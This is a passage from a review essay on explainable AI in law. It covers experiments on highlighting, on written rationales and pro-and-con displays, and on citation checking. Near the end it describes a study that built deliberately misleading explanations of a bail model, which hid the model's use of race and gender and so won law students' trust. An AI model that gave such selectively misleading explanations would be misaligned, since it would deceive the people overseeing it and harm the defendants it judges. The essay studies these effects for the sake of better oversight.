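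A real solver doesn't remove the need to check, either. When one model translated a clause that required a party to return all materials on request, it added permissions and surviving obligations that the clause didn't contain. Z3 would reason correctly from those invented terms, just as the second stage of Branting's model would from a wrong feature. The annotators agreed on only 81 percent of the labels, mostly because they differed over which unstated assumptions a reader may make.

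### Predicting the next answer

Most of these tests check whether an explanation mentions one particular influence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes a broader approach and argues that models' explanations of themselves help predict what they will do. After a model explains its answer to one question, a predictor guesses its answers to similar questions. If the explanation makes the guesses more accurate, it carries information about the model. The paper criticizes earlier tests for changing only one concept at a time, or for making random changes that produce incoherent questions. It instead takes similar cases from existing datasets, and measures similarity by the number of features on which two cases differ.

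This is compatible with the hint tests. Suppose an auditor can predict the Tavelin model's answers in 150 of 200 similar files without its explanations, and in 170 with them. The explanations would be informative about the model in general, even if none of them mentioned that it treats respondents from one country more harshly. Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree fits such a result. But an average gain in prediction does little to help a respondent from that country. The evidence so far also comes from tables of features, which are much easier to compare than case files.

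## Whether highlighted text makes legal review faster or more accurate

Tests on models can't settle whether highlights help readers, because an unfaithful highlight can still save time and a faithful one can be useless. Some researchers have therefore measured how fast and how well people work on legal documents with and without highlights. One team found no benefit. Two others, which studied the same tool and shared a member, found large time savings.

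### Experiments with and without highlights

In *Cognitive Assistance for Administrative Adjudication*, Branting, Yeh and colleagues hypothesized that highlighting the important facts of a case would leave citizens and decision-makers better informed. *Scalable and explainable legal prediction* reports a test of this idea with 61 people, using domain-name disputes. A model predicted outcomes, and its attention weights determined which passages to highlight. The highlights did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of participants' decisions, and Branting describes the attempt as ineffective for decision support.

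Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, got a very different result with a tool that drafts one-sentence summaries of complaints, the documents that start a civil lawsuit in the United States. Two legally trained specialists checked the drafts for correctness and style with no highlights, with attention highlights and with overlap highlights. Attention highlights shaded the words in the complaint that the model had weighted most heavily while generating the summary. Overlap highlights shaded any wording in the complaint that also appeared in the summary.

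Attention highlights cut the average review time from 148 seconds to 83, or by 44 percent, according to *Building a Better Lawyer*, a later account by Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024). Overlap highlights saved no significant time. One reason may be that they can only mark what the summary already contains, so they don't help a reviewer looking for what it left out. The reviewers used the attention highlights to add to the summaries and reported more trust in the model. But the study had only two reviewers, and it did not score quality because both had to keep working on each summary until it was acceptable.

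Nielsen and colleagues then tested the same tool on a different task with more people, 206 students from nine American law schools. Each student read the same three complaints and answered questions about them, with the text and questions side by side on the screen. The team randomly assigned students to see the complaint alone, with a one-sentence summary, with attention highlighting, or with both. Thomson Reuters, which uses the tool, employed two of the four researchers under an agreement that guaranteed academic freedom.

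Students without AI help spent an average of 1,338 seconds on the three complaints. Those with only highlighting spent 941 seconds, 29.7 percent less, saving a little over two minutes per complaint. The summary alone saved no time. Students who had both kinds of help seemed to be slower than those with only highlighting, but the evidence is weak (p < 0.1, where the usual threshold is 0.05). The researchers had not committed to any of these comparisons in advance.

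Average accuracy was between 85.4 and 87.7 percent in all four groups. The researchers tested the groups for equivalence and could rule out a difference of half a standard deviation, or about seven percentage points. They could have missed a smaller loss, and a firm that reviews thousands of complaints might well care about a loss of three points.

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of XAI on Legal Process*, had already analysed how the same students read, so the two papers count as one experiment. Each second, the interface recorded which lines were on the screen. Highlighting made no significant difference to how students divided their time among the parts of a complaint. In one of the three documents, students with highlighting moved through the text at a more uniform pace.

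### Finding text and judging an output

The most likely reason for the conflicting results is that the participants had different tasks. The law students were typically asked for facts such as the state where a debt collector had its address for service. The complaint contains the answer, so they could stop reading once they found it. The people in Branting's experiment had to reach a decision, which is seldom contained in a single sentence. In the Tavelin dispute, a highlight can help the panelist find the date on the price list, but not decide whether that date should count as evidence of earlier trade.

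It is also easier to know when to stop looking for a particular fact. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that the students kept searching until they found each answer, which would explain why the help saved time but didn't improve accuracy. About a third of the students rated their own performance, and these ratings predicted their accuracy. A panelist looking for anything that might defeat a complaint, however, can't easily tell whether there is nothing to find or they just haven't found it yet.

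The students had to make one judgment, whether the plaintiff should win on the merits. Highlighting did not change their answers or shorten the reasons they typed. This is some evidence that highlighting didn't bias them, but the question had no correct answer in the experiment, so the results can't show whether anyone judged better or worse.

Even for the easier task, it is not clear how highlighting saved time. If it pointed students to the answers, those with highlighting might have done better on questions whose answers were shaded, and they did not. But students could search for as long as they liked, so the benefit might have appeared only in their times. A better test would compare how long they spent on questions with shaded and unshaded answers.

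The 2023 analysis of reading time doesn't resolve this either, because it compared students who had a summary with students who had a summary and highlighting. The 30 percent saving came from comparing the two groups without a summary. The shading may also have made the highlights less useful for directing readers to important words. The interface shaded each word by the square root of its weight, so a word with a sixteenth of the highest weight got a quarter of the maximum shading. This makes weakly weighted words easier to see, but the most heavily weighted ones stand out less.

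The tasks and the models both differed. The summary model was trained on 800,000 court cases and summaries of them written by editors, so it probably tends to give weight to facts that a reader would want. A model that predicts outcomes might give weight to a sentence about the respondent's silence, which is of little use to a panelist judging the merits.

Branting's team may also have missed a real benefit. Judging by the p-value of 0.01 and groups of about 51 students, the saving in the law-student experiment was roughly half a standard deviation. If 61 people were split into two equal groups, an effect of that size would reach statistical significance only about half the time. The null result is therefore weak evidence that highlights can't help with decisions, but a provider can't cite it as evidence that they do.

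### When the output or the highlight is wrong

None of these results show whether highlighting helps people reject wrong outputs. Nielsen and colleagues started with 100 randomly selected complaints and considered only the 58 whose summaries two attorneys had both rated ready to publish. Neither attorney was satisfied with the summaries of nine others, which could have been used to test whether highlighting helps people notice a bad summary. Nielsen and colleagues call the effect of AI mistakes a key area for future work. The students who gained the most had no summary, so they had no output to accept or reject.

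The two reviewers in the earlier study probably saw some faulty summaries, since correcting them was part of the job. But the study did not score quality, so we can't tell whether they caught more or fewer faults with highlights. Cutting a review from 148 seconds to 83 does not help the employer if the reviewer misses an error they would have caught in the longer time.

Branting's result combines right and wrong predictions in one measure of accuracy. If highlights led people to accept more of both, the gains and losses could have cancelled out.

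Highlights may help least when the model's prediction is wrong because, as Nielsen and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper, a model that gets the answer wrong is also more likely to highlight the wrong places. If the Tavelin model recommends "transfer" because it gave no weight to Orre's price list, the price list will be unshaded. The panelist, who most needs help in such a case, may then take the lack of shading as a sign that the list doesn't matter.

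Outside law, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, varied the quality of highlights. Their participants were crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and the texts came from two collections for literature reviews and one from Amazon. On two of the three collections, workers decided faster when all the highlights were good than when there were none. Bad highlights could lower their accuracy. The researchers think some workers may have realised that the highlights were useless and looked elsewhere in the text.

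Lawyers might be better at ignoring bad highlights, or they might rely on highlights more because they have less time. Crowd workers are a poor guide to how lawyers would perform, because their accuracy was very low when Nielsen and colleagues piloted the complaint task with them, even though pay depended on performance.

### What lawyers think of highlights

In *Explainable artificial intelligence, lawyer's perspective* (Górski and Ramakrishna, 2021), legal professionals judged the accuracy of highlights meant to explain how a program classified legal texts. Three scoring methods, LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, produced the highlights. These ratings measure how plausible the highlights seem to lawyers. They can help a developer rule out a method whose highlights make no sense, but they don't show whether the best-rated method would help lawyers work faster or make fewer mistakes.

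People can be wrong about whether highlights helped them. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, a 2023 experiment outside law, most participants in every group called their highlights helpful, but their performance on the task showed that two of the four highlighting methods, SHAP and BERTSum, did not help. A law firm that chose its software by asking staff which highlights they liked could likewise end up with highlights that don't help.

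For *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) interviewed 22 legal professionals with an average of 16.5 years in the profession. One of the prototypes they demonstrated shows the full text with some words in black and others in shades of grey. The program repeatedly shortens each sentence while keeping it grammatical, and the shading shows which words remain. The shading doesn't explain a recommendation, but it raises the same question of what people miss when software selects which words stand out.

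Several participants expected to skim faster with the highlighted text, and some said it resembled their own highlighting. Others worried about small words that can change the meaning of a clause, such as "at least", or "must" instead of "may". One called the display "totally useless" because a lawyer has to read every word. Another would use it only after a full reading, to refresh their memory. Small words matter in the domain-name Policy, for example, which requires the complainant to prove that the holder registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith. If the "and" is pale grey, a hurried reader might think that proving either one is enough.

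Ten participants preferred this display to an AI-generated summary, and four preferred the summary. One of the ten explained that a generated summary doesn't show what it left out. Any method that marks the original text avoids this problem, at least for readers who check the unmarked parts. Swoopes and colleagues did not measure speed or accuracy, and their interviews can't show how many readers would check those parts.

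### Older models

All three legal experiments used models that current systems have superseded. The tool for summarizing complaints was a pointer-generator network, an older kind of model that writes summaries partly by copying words from the source. Nielsen and colleagues collected their data between January and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In 2024, they noted that consumer language models did not readily offer this kind of highlighting, and they urged developers of legal products to add it.

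No replication with a current language model appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026, so the size of the earlier time savings may not carry over. A newer model might write better summaries, leaving reviewers less to fix and reducing the time that highlights could save. It might also make rarer mistakes that are harder to notice. The difference between finding a fact and judging a case will probably remain, because it depends more on the reader's task than on the model.

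### Timelines, graphs and other displays

Highlights leave a document in its original order, but other displays rearrange it. *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that helps people without legal training read a court judgment. The tool adds a summary, a timeline, a logic graph, a view of the evidence and an AI guide that answers questions, with links back to the passages they draw on.

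Sixteen Chinese participants each read one judgment as an ordinary PDF and another with JudgmentLens. Both judgments were 14 pages long and concerned theft by several people. The researchers varied the order of the judgments and which one was shown in JudgmentLens. The participants answered five questions about each judgment, on topics such as the outcome, the disputed issues and the treatment of evidence.

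| Measure | PDF | JudgmentLens | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in minutes | 14.69 | 10.44 | −4.25 (−7.62 to −0.88) |
| Score on the questions, out of 10 | 7.75 | 8.81 | +1.06 (−0.11 to 2.24) |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 3.95 | 5.45 | +1.50 (0.70 to 2.30) |
| Workload, out of 7 | 4.61 | 2.96 | −1.65 (−2.27 to −1.03) |

The readers took 28.9 percent less time, close to the saving from highlighting among law students. They found the work much easier and felt that they understood the decision better. Their scores were also higher, but the interval for the difference includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that their understanding improved. With only 16 people, it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

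As in the law-student experiment, participants did not need to catch errors, because the researchers had checked the facts, rulings and linked passages against the judgments beforehand. The participants were also reading finished decisions and had no recommendation to accept or reject.

Everyone in the JudgmentLens condition had all of its features, so the times can't show which ones helped. When the 16 participants ranked the features by usefulness, 11 put the summary first and only one put the logic graph first. By contrast, the summary in the law-student experiment saved no time, but it was a single sentence, and its readers had legal training and were looking for details it couldn't contain.

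Participants gave the links to the source mixed reviews. After the main comparison, they all read a third judgment as a PDF with DeepSeek, a general-purpose chatbot, and then rated all three ways of reading. They gave the plain PDF the highest average rating for verifiability, 5.50 out of 7, against 4.63 for JudgmentLens and 3.63 for the PDF with DeepSeek. Yet 13 of the 16 ranked JudgmentLens first for checking sources efficiently. One participant complained that a link could open several passages at once, and that they then had to read them all. Participants always used the chatbot last and with a different case, so these ratings are only suggestive.

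The experiment also doesn't test an argument diagram like the one for the Tavelin dispute, where the panelist can remove an objection and see the result change. Such diagrams are worth testing because they resemble legal reasoning, but that resemblance doesn't show that they improve decisions. Researchers could give some lawyers the diagram and others the same claims as a plain list, and leave Orre's price list out of both. If the lawyers with the diagram were less likely to find the price list in the file, the diagram's tidy structure would be harming their review.

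## Whether written explanations help people catch wrong answers

Unlike a shaded sentence, a written explanation gives a reason that the panelist can check against the file. Experiments on whether this helps people reject wrong recommendations have had conflicting results, sometimes even with the same kind of question.

### Accepting right answers and recovering from wrong ones

An evaluator can reach the right answer by accepting a right recommendation, or by rejecting a wrong one and finding the right answer themselves. If a is the model's accuracy, then:

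joint accuracy = a × (acceptance when the model is right) + (1 − a) × (recovery when it is wrong)

Acceptance is the share of right recommendations that people accept. Recovery is the share of wrong recommendations for which people choose the right answer instead. If the only options are to order a transfer or deny it, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation automatically chooses the right answer. With four options, someone can reject a wrong answer and pick another wrong one, so recovery is harder than rejection.

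If an explanation raises acceptance by x points and lowers recovery by y points, joint accuracy still rises whenever a × x is greater than (1 − a) × y, where a is the share of answers the model gets right. One extra point of acceptance makes up for 1.5 lost points of recovery if the model is right 60 percent of the time, and for almost seven if it is right 87 percent of the time.

Older experiments, most of them outside law, may make explanations look more useful for catching wrong answers than they are. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies in which explanations seemed to improve decisions. In nearly all of them, the model alone was more accurate than the people who worked with it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 percent of the time, people with the model 74.6 percent, and the model alone 87.0 percent. When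 a model is that much better than its users, an explanation that only made people defer to the model more would still improve their accuracy.

### A large gain on law-school admission questions

American law schools use the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) to select students. A logical reasoning question on the test gives a short argument and several options, and the test-taker might have to choose the option that would weaken the argument. The question contains all the information needed to answer it, so test-takers need no legal knowledge. Experiments with these questions therefore test careful reading and reasoning rather than legal judgment.

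Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, randomly assigned 80 people to four groups of 20. Each person answered ten LSAT questions with a model's prediction on the screen, and the prediction was right for six of the ten. One group saw only the prediction. Each of the other three also saw one addition: the model's probabilities for the options, an explanation by LSAT experts, or an explanation by the model.

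| Participants saw the prediction and | Acceptance when right | Recovery when wrong | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The identity reproduces the last column. For the model's explanations, 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.725, and for the prediction alone, 0.6 × 0.625 + 0.4 × 0.275 = 0.485. Of the 24-point difference, 16 points come from accepting more right predictions and 8 from recovering more often from wrong ones. Supporters of explanations hope for this result. The group with the model's explanations was also the only one to beat the model's own accuracy of 60 percent.

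Cohen and colleagues used ChatGPT-5 to produce the predictions, the explanations and the probabilities. For the explanations, they prompted it to write one or two sentences on each of the four options, describing the option's content and how it relates to the argument. They did not ask it to defend its answer. People who saw a wrong prediction could therefore also read a comment on the right option.

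A model's comment on an option it did not choose might reveal that the option is correct. Suppose a question asks which fact would weaken the claim that a new bus lane reduced traffic. The model predicts option B but describes option D as offering another cause for the drop in traffic. A reader who knows how to weaken a causal claim can then choose D. Cohen and colleagues showed the comments unedited and do not report checking whether they revealed answers in this way.

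One revealing comment could have had a large effect, because each person saw only four wrong predictions. Suppose all 20 people saw the same four, and a comment led everyone to the right answer on one of them. If 30 percent then recovered on each of the other three, total recovery would be (1.00 + 3 × 0.30) / 4 = 47.5 percent, exactly the reported figure. The 30 percent is close to the 27.5 percent who recovered with the prediction alone. Researchers could easily check this by giving people the comments without the prediction and measuring how often they found the right answer.

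The recovery statistics also need checking because the paper reports the same test statistic, 22.30, for differences in recovery and for differences in overall accuracy. Two different measures would rarely give identical values, so one of them may be a copying error. The gain in overall accuracy is too large to dismiss as chance, but the gain in recovery is based on 38 correct answers out of 80, compared with 22 out of 80.

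The comparison group, which saw only the model's prediction, also did badly. These people scored 48.5 percent, but would have scored 60 percent by accepting every prediction. No group worked without the model, so it is hard to tell whether they were poor at these questions, distrusted the model or weren't trying very hard. If they were skimming, the comments might have helped mainly by making people consider each option.

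The experts' explanations helped much less than ChatGPT's, which is also odd. The expert ones came from Bansal and colleagues, who had shortened a commercial study guide's explanations of the right answers. The guide didn't explain the wrong options, so they wrote those explanations themselves in the same tone. A wrong answer could then come with an explanation that sounded as competent as the guide's. ChatGPT's comments were probably more neutral, since the prompt asked for a description of each option.

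### The same kind of question without the gain

Bansal and colleagues ran their own experiments with 1,626 people on LSAT questions, beer reviews and book reviews. They chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that neither could do well just by deferring to the other. For the LSAT questions, the explanations were short written arguments for an answer. Some versions explained only the recommended answer, others also explained the runner-up, and an adaptive version explained the runner-up only when the model's confidence was low.

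People working with the model did better than people or the model alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy over showing only the model's confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the model was right (higher acceptance) and less accurate when it was wrong (lower recovery), and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

It is harder for explanations to improve on a prediction shown with its confidence than on a bare prediction, because confidence can itself warn people about weak answers. In the newer LSAT experiment, confidence couldn't do this because ChatGPT-5 usually gave its answer a very high probability whether or not it was right. This difference may explain why Bansal's team found no overall gain from explanations, but not why explanations made people less accurate when the recommendation was wrong.

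*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison in a preregistered study of 559 people. Each person answered ten LSAT questions with a chatbot that was right on five of them. One group got only GPT-5's answers, and another also got a summary of the model's reasoning. The average scores were 6.18 with the answers alone and 6.11 with the summary.

Based on the reported averages and spread, the 95 percent confidence interval for the summary's effect runs from a loss of about 0.4 questions to a gain of about 0.2. A gain of 24 percentage points would have been 2.4 questions. Because the model was right half the time, joint accuracy is the average of acceptance and recovery. If the summary raised one, it must have lowered the other by a similar amount.

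Sessions also took longer with summaries, at 59 minutes on average compared with 43 without, although part of the difference comes from extra rating questions that only people with explanations had to answer.

Another group in that experiment read a model's full reasoning before deciding whether to reveal its answer, and scored only 5.46. This reasoning came from a different model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5 provides only summaries. The length of the reasoning, the model that wrote it and the delay before the answer all differed, so the lower score can't show that long explanations are harmful.

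Fernandes's experiment is stronger evidence than Cohen's about ordinary rationales because it is much larger and its summary describes how the model reached its own answer, which is closer to what legal products offer. Cohen's experiment is better evidence that comments on every option can help, if none of the comments revealed the answers.

### Matching posts to criminal provisions

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to legal work. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and give their reasons. On a form like Facebook's, a German user has to pick the criminal provision that the post violates.

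The experiment had 450 participants in Germany, 150 in each of three groups. Each person looked through a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to pick a provision and explain the choice. One group worked without AI, another saw one recommended provision with a short rationale, and the third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none recommended. The third group's display follows Tim Miller's proposal for "evaluative AI".

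In both AI groups, the model's help was right for one illegal post and, by the researchers' design, wrong for the other. For a post urging readers to burn down some offices, the right provision is § 111 of the Criminal Code, on public incitement to crime. A near miss would be § 126, on threatening to commit offences. An overbroad suggestion would be § 130, on incitement to hatred, and an irrelevant one would be § 201a, on intimate photographs. The pro-and-con display gave stronger supporting arguments for the wrong provision than for the alternatives.

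When the model was wrong, 46.0 percent of people who saw a recommendation and rationale chose the right provision, compared with 74.0 percent of people who saw the pro-and-con display. When the model was right, 86.7 percent chose correctly with the recommendation and 82.0 percent with the display. The second difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers also couldn't establish that the two designs were equally accurate in that case. The median decision took 204 seconds with the recommendation and 236 seconds with the display.

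The display helped most with near misses, where the odds of choosing the right provision were about 11 times as high with it. Sekwenz and colleagues write that it helped with every kind of error, but their model implies almost no benefit when the suggested provision was irrelevant. Multiplying the model's two odds ratios, 10.96 × 0.07, gives about 0.8, where 1 would mean no difference. This makes sense, because people hardly need a list of arguments to see that a provision on intimate photographs doesn't apply to a call for arson.

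### The accuracy at which the two designs tie

A recommendation with a rationale did slightly better when the model was right, and the pro-and-con display did much better when it was wrong. The better design therefore depends on how often the model is right. The two tie when:

0.867a + 0.460(1 − a) = 0.820a + 0.740(1 − a)

This simplifies to 0.047a = 0.280(1 − a), so a is about 0.86. The table applies the identity at several levels of accuracy, including the experiment's 50 percent.

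| Model accuracy | Joint accuracy with recommendation and rationale | Joint accuracy with pro-and-con display |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.4% | 78.0% |
| 70% | 74.5% | 79.6% |
| 86% | 81.0% | 80.9% |
| 95% | 84.7% | 81.6% |

The tie at 86 percent is a rough estimate. With 150 people in each group, the true difference on right recommendations could plausibly range from 13 points in favour of the rationale to 3 or 4 in favour of the display. If it were 13 points in favour of the rationale, and the gap on wrong recommendations were still 28 points, the tie would fall to about 68 percent. If there were no difference, the display would be better for any model that ever made a mistake. The calculation also assumes that people would treat a model that is right 95 percent of the time as they treated this one. They would probably learn to question it less, which would lower recovery.

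Some mistakes also matter more than others. A model that always recommended a transfer would be right in about 89 percent of WIPO's domain-name cases, which is above the accuracy at which the displays tie. But all its mistakes would be recommendations to take a name from a respondent who should keep it. If the organisation counted accepting a wrong recommendation as twice as serious as rejecting a right one, the tie would move to about 92 percent, and the organisation should choose the pro-and-con display.

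### What the pro-and-con result leaves open

The accuracy tests compare the two AI groups only with each other. The group without AI is included in the comparison of people's own written reasons, but not in the tests of how often they chose the right provision. The 46 and 74 percent figures therefore don't show whether the display made people more accurate than they would be without AI. If people without AI would choose the right provision 74 percent of the time, the wrong recommendation made people much less accurate and the display prevented that drop. If they would choose it only 46 percent of the time, the wrong recommendation did not reduce accuracy and the display helped people do better than they could alone.

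No group got a recommendation without a rationale, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rationale from that of the recommendation. People may have chosen the wrong provision because they found the rationale convincing, or only because the interface had highlighted it. The pro-and-con display removed the highlighted choice and added arguments about other provisions, and either change could explain its advantage.

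Some of the study's conditions also favoured the display. It always included the right provision, even when the arguments supported a wrong one. Many of the other provisions had only minimal or placeholder text, so people may have used the fuller arguments to narrow their choice to a few provisions. The two illegal posts were variants of the same case, so about half of the participants had seen correct help on a similar post before they saw the wrong help. Both AI groups had this advantage, but it could have made recovering from the wrong help easier than it would be in practice.

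In the Tavelin dispute, a good pro-and-con display would put Orre's price list among the arguments for denial. But the model would have to find the list and identify it as relevant. If it missed the list, the arguments for denial would be weak, and the panelist might conclude that Orre had no real case.

Choosing the right provision also didn't lead people to write better reasons. Two trained coders rated the participants' own explanations on four scales, including coverage of the legal elements and depth of reasoning, and found no reliable difference between any of the groups. The unaided group's ratings were slightly lower on all four scales, so the detailed results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that a recommendation with a rationale can make these explanations worse than unaided ones. For someone who thinks law mainly needs justification, the display therefore helped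 with only part of the task.

Other designs that discourage overreliance haven't reliably improved decisions overall. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three of them with 400 people, who answered LSAT questions and estimation problems before and after seeing a language model's advice. The designs reduced overreliance but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. The pro-and-con display looks better so far, because any loss when the recommendation was right was much smaller than the gain when it was wrong.

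### Whether the reader can check the explanation

These results may differ because explanations help when readers can check them against the text in front of them. This follows from the supporters' argument that checking a step can take less effort than deciding from scratch. An LSAT question contains all the evidence for its answer. Someone reporting an illegal post can see the post but may not know how German law distinguishes incitement from a threat, so they can't easily tell whether a rationale for the wrong provision has misstated the difference.

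That fits the gain in Cohen's study and the poor recovery with Sekwenz's rationales, but not the other LSAT experiments. Participants in Bansal's and Fernandes's studies also had everything they needed on the screen, but explanations didn't improve their scores. So an explanation isn't necessarily useful just because people can check it.

Cohen's team also ran an experiment outside law with visual puzzles, in which 100 people looked for the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Again, the puzzles contained all the evidence. Yet people with written explanations recovered from only 16.2 percent of wrong predictions, the lowest rate of any group, compared with 37.5 percent for people who saw the model's probabilities. Cohen and colleagues think readers had trouble translating sentences into shapes. If so, an explanation also has to be in a form that people can easily compare with the evidence.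 That might explain the puzzle results, but not why written explanations failed in two experiments with LSAT questions, which are also written.

Another possibility is that explanations help when they cover the alternatives as well as the recommended answer. The table compares the two ideas.

| Study and explanation | Is all the evidence on the screen? | Does the explanation cover alternatives? | Result |
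|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT comments | Yes | Yes, every option | Large gain over prediction alone |
| Fernandes and colleagues, reasoning summary | Yes | Not by design | No gain over answer alone |
| Bansal and colleagues, LSAT explanations | Yes | In some versions | No gain over showing confidence |
| Sekwenz and colleagues, rationale | The post, but not the legal background | No | 46% recovery |
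| Sekwenz and colleagues, pro-and-con display | The post, but not the legal background | Yes, several provisions | 74% recovery |

Covering the alternatives fits the results somewhat better. Comments on four options may conflict with each other or with the recommendation, which could alert people to a mistake, whereas a single rationale for a wrong answer can be coherent throughout. Outside law, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* (2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies.

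Bansal's results count against this idea, because explaining the runner-up did not significantly improve accuracy. In a pilot with beer reviews, explaining the runner-up made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but explaining only the predicted answer gave better results overall. Two explanations may also be too few when there are four options, since the right answer may be one of the other two.

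Checking still seems necessary to catch some errors, even if it isn't sufficient. The panelist can't determine whether Orre's price list is genuine by comparing rationales. None of these experiments varied the coverage of alternatives and the access to evidence independently, which would be necessary to separate the two ideas.

### Citations as explanations that people can check

A citation can give readers evidence that a rationale lacks. In the same experiment with 308 people, participants relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources. This result is encouraging for legal products, which often attach a citation to each claim. But the participants were not lawyers, and a legal source usually takes more work to read than an ordinary web page.

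Citations can also fail. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues of leading legal research tools, including products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. These tools search a collection of documents before they answer, yet they produced hallucinated content more than 17 percent of the time. That figure doesn't show how many of the errors a reader could catch by looking up a citation. A quick search will show whether a cited case exists, but somebody has to read the case to tell whether it supports the claim.

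In the Tavelin dispute, a rationale might cite Annex 3 as evidence that Orre registered the name to profit from the company's reputation. The annex contains a screenshot of the paid links, which shows how Orre uses the site now but not why he registered the name in 2014. A panelist who only confirmed that the annex exists would miss this, and even one who opened it might see the links and accept the claim.

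Farzi and colleagues built a prototype that tries to find such gaps in summaries of depositions, the records of testimony witnesses give under oath before trial. The nine transcripts in their dataset average about 3,760 lines, so a lawyer can't quickly check a summary by rereading the transcript. A language model first extracts individual facts from the transcript, with page and line numbers for each. Another model then compares the summary with this list and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing.

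The tool also rates each citation for accuracy, coverage and sufficiency. In one example, a summary describes a $10 million life insurance policy. The cited lines support the amount but not the type of policy. The tool marks the citation as accurate and covered, but insufficient. The lawyer can click through to the lines and decide whether to correct the summary.

The list of missing facts may be even more useful than the citation ratings, because checking citations can't reveal an omission. In Tavelin's case, a similar tool might extract the 2009 price list as a fact and mark it as missing from the rationale, which would lead the panelist to the evidence that could change the result. But a language model also makes the list of facts, and if it overlooks the price list, the tool can't mark it as missing.

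Farzi's team describes a prototype but reports no experiment with users, so it isn't known whether lawyers catch more errors with it. One of the three researchers works for Nextpoint, which funded the project. The prototype uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. Better models are now available, and the design would work with other models. A better model would probably make fewer rating mistakes, but lawyers would still need to know how many it makes.

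In a hypothetical example, a summary has 40 citations, and four of them don't support their claims. The tool flags three of those four, plus two that do support their claims. A lawyer who opens only the flagged passages reads five instead of 40 and finds three of the four errors. The tool rated the fourth "sufficient", so the lawyer has less reason to open it than if the tool had given no rating.

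## Whether explanations raise trust regardless of correctness

A lawyer who sees a citation marked "sufficient" may trust it more without knowing whether it is right. Sceptics expect explanations in general to have this effect. Studies that seem to confirm it often measure different things. Some measure stated trust by asking people how much they trust a system. Others measure acceptance, which is how often people follow the system's recommendations. A smaller number measure acceptance separately for right and wrong recommendations.

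To show that explanations cause overreliance, a study has to count how often people follow correct recommendations separately from how often they follow incorrect ones. A higher trust rating may be deserved if the model is accurate, and the extra recommendations that people follow may all be correct.

### A bail model that law students rejected

American judges decide whether a defendant can go free until trial, partly by predicting whether that person will flee or commit another crime. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, deliberately built misleading explanations of a model that makes this prediction. They first showed 47 law students the 37 features in a dataset of about 32,000 released defendants and asked which ones a model should and shouldn't use. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use previous jail time and failures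 to appear in court.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features that the students wanted. For example, it classed certain African American defendants as risky if they were men who paid no rent. The model was a short list of rules, so the researchers could show it to some students and find out whether they would trust it once they knew how it worked.

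They also used a program to produce three sets of rules that imitated the model. The program looked for simple rules that agreed with the model's predictions. To make an explanation misleading, the researchers kept race and gender out of the rules, and in one version they also set the program to favor the features the students wanted. Herman worried about explanations that suit the reader, and here the researchers made them on purpose.

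Each of 41 students saw either the model or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Earlier jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Students who would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both pairs of features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
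| Explanation with neither pair | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted pair | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, so 9.1 percent is probably one student out of 11. Even so, a difference between 9 and 88 percent is very unlikely to be due to chance. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

An explanation can leave out race and still match 98 percent of the predictions because other features are correlated with race. A provider could truthfully advertise 98.2 percent agreement for the most misleading explanation in the table. Rudin made the reverse point about COMPAS, that an imitation that used race couldn't prove that COMPAS itself did.

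This is good evidence that an explanation can lead legally trained people to trust a model they would otherwise reject, but not that any explanation will. The students missed the model's use of race and gender when the explanation hid it, but only 10 percent trusted the model when the explanation mentioned both, so they were reacting to what the explanation contained.

The experiment also had no group that learned only what the model was for. The 88 percent is high compared with students who saw the model's rules, but might not be compared with students who saw no explanation. And the students judged the model as a whole; they did not accept or reject recommendations about individual defendants.

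Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people question the model, for instance by asking how it treats defendants of different races. Six other students tried this, and only one trusted the model. That is encouraging, but with only six people, the true share who would trust it could be from below 1 percent to 64 percent.

### Whether decision-makers follow the advice more often

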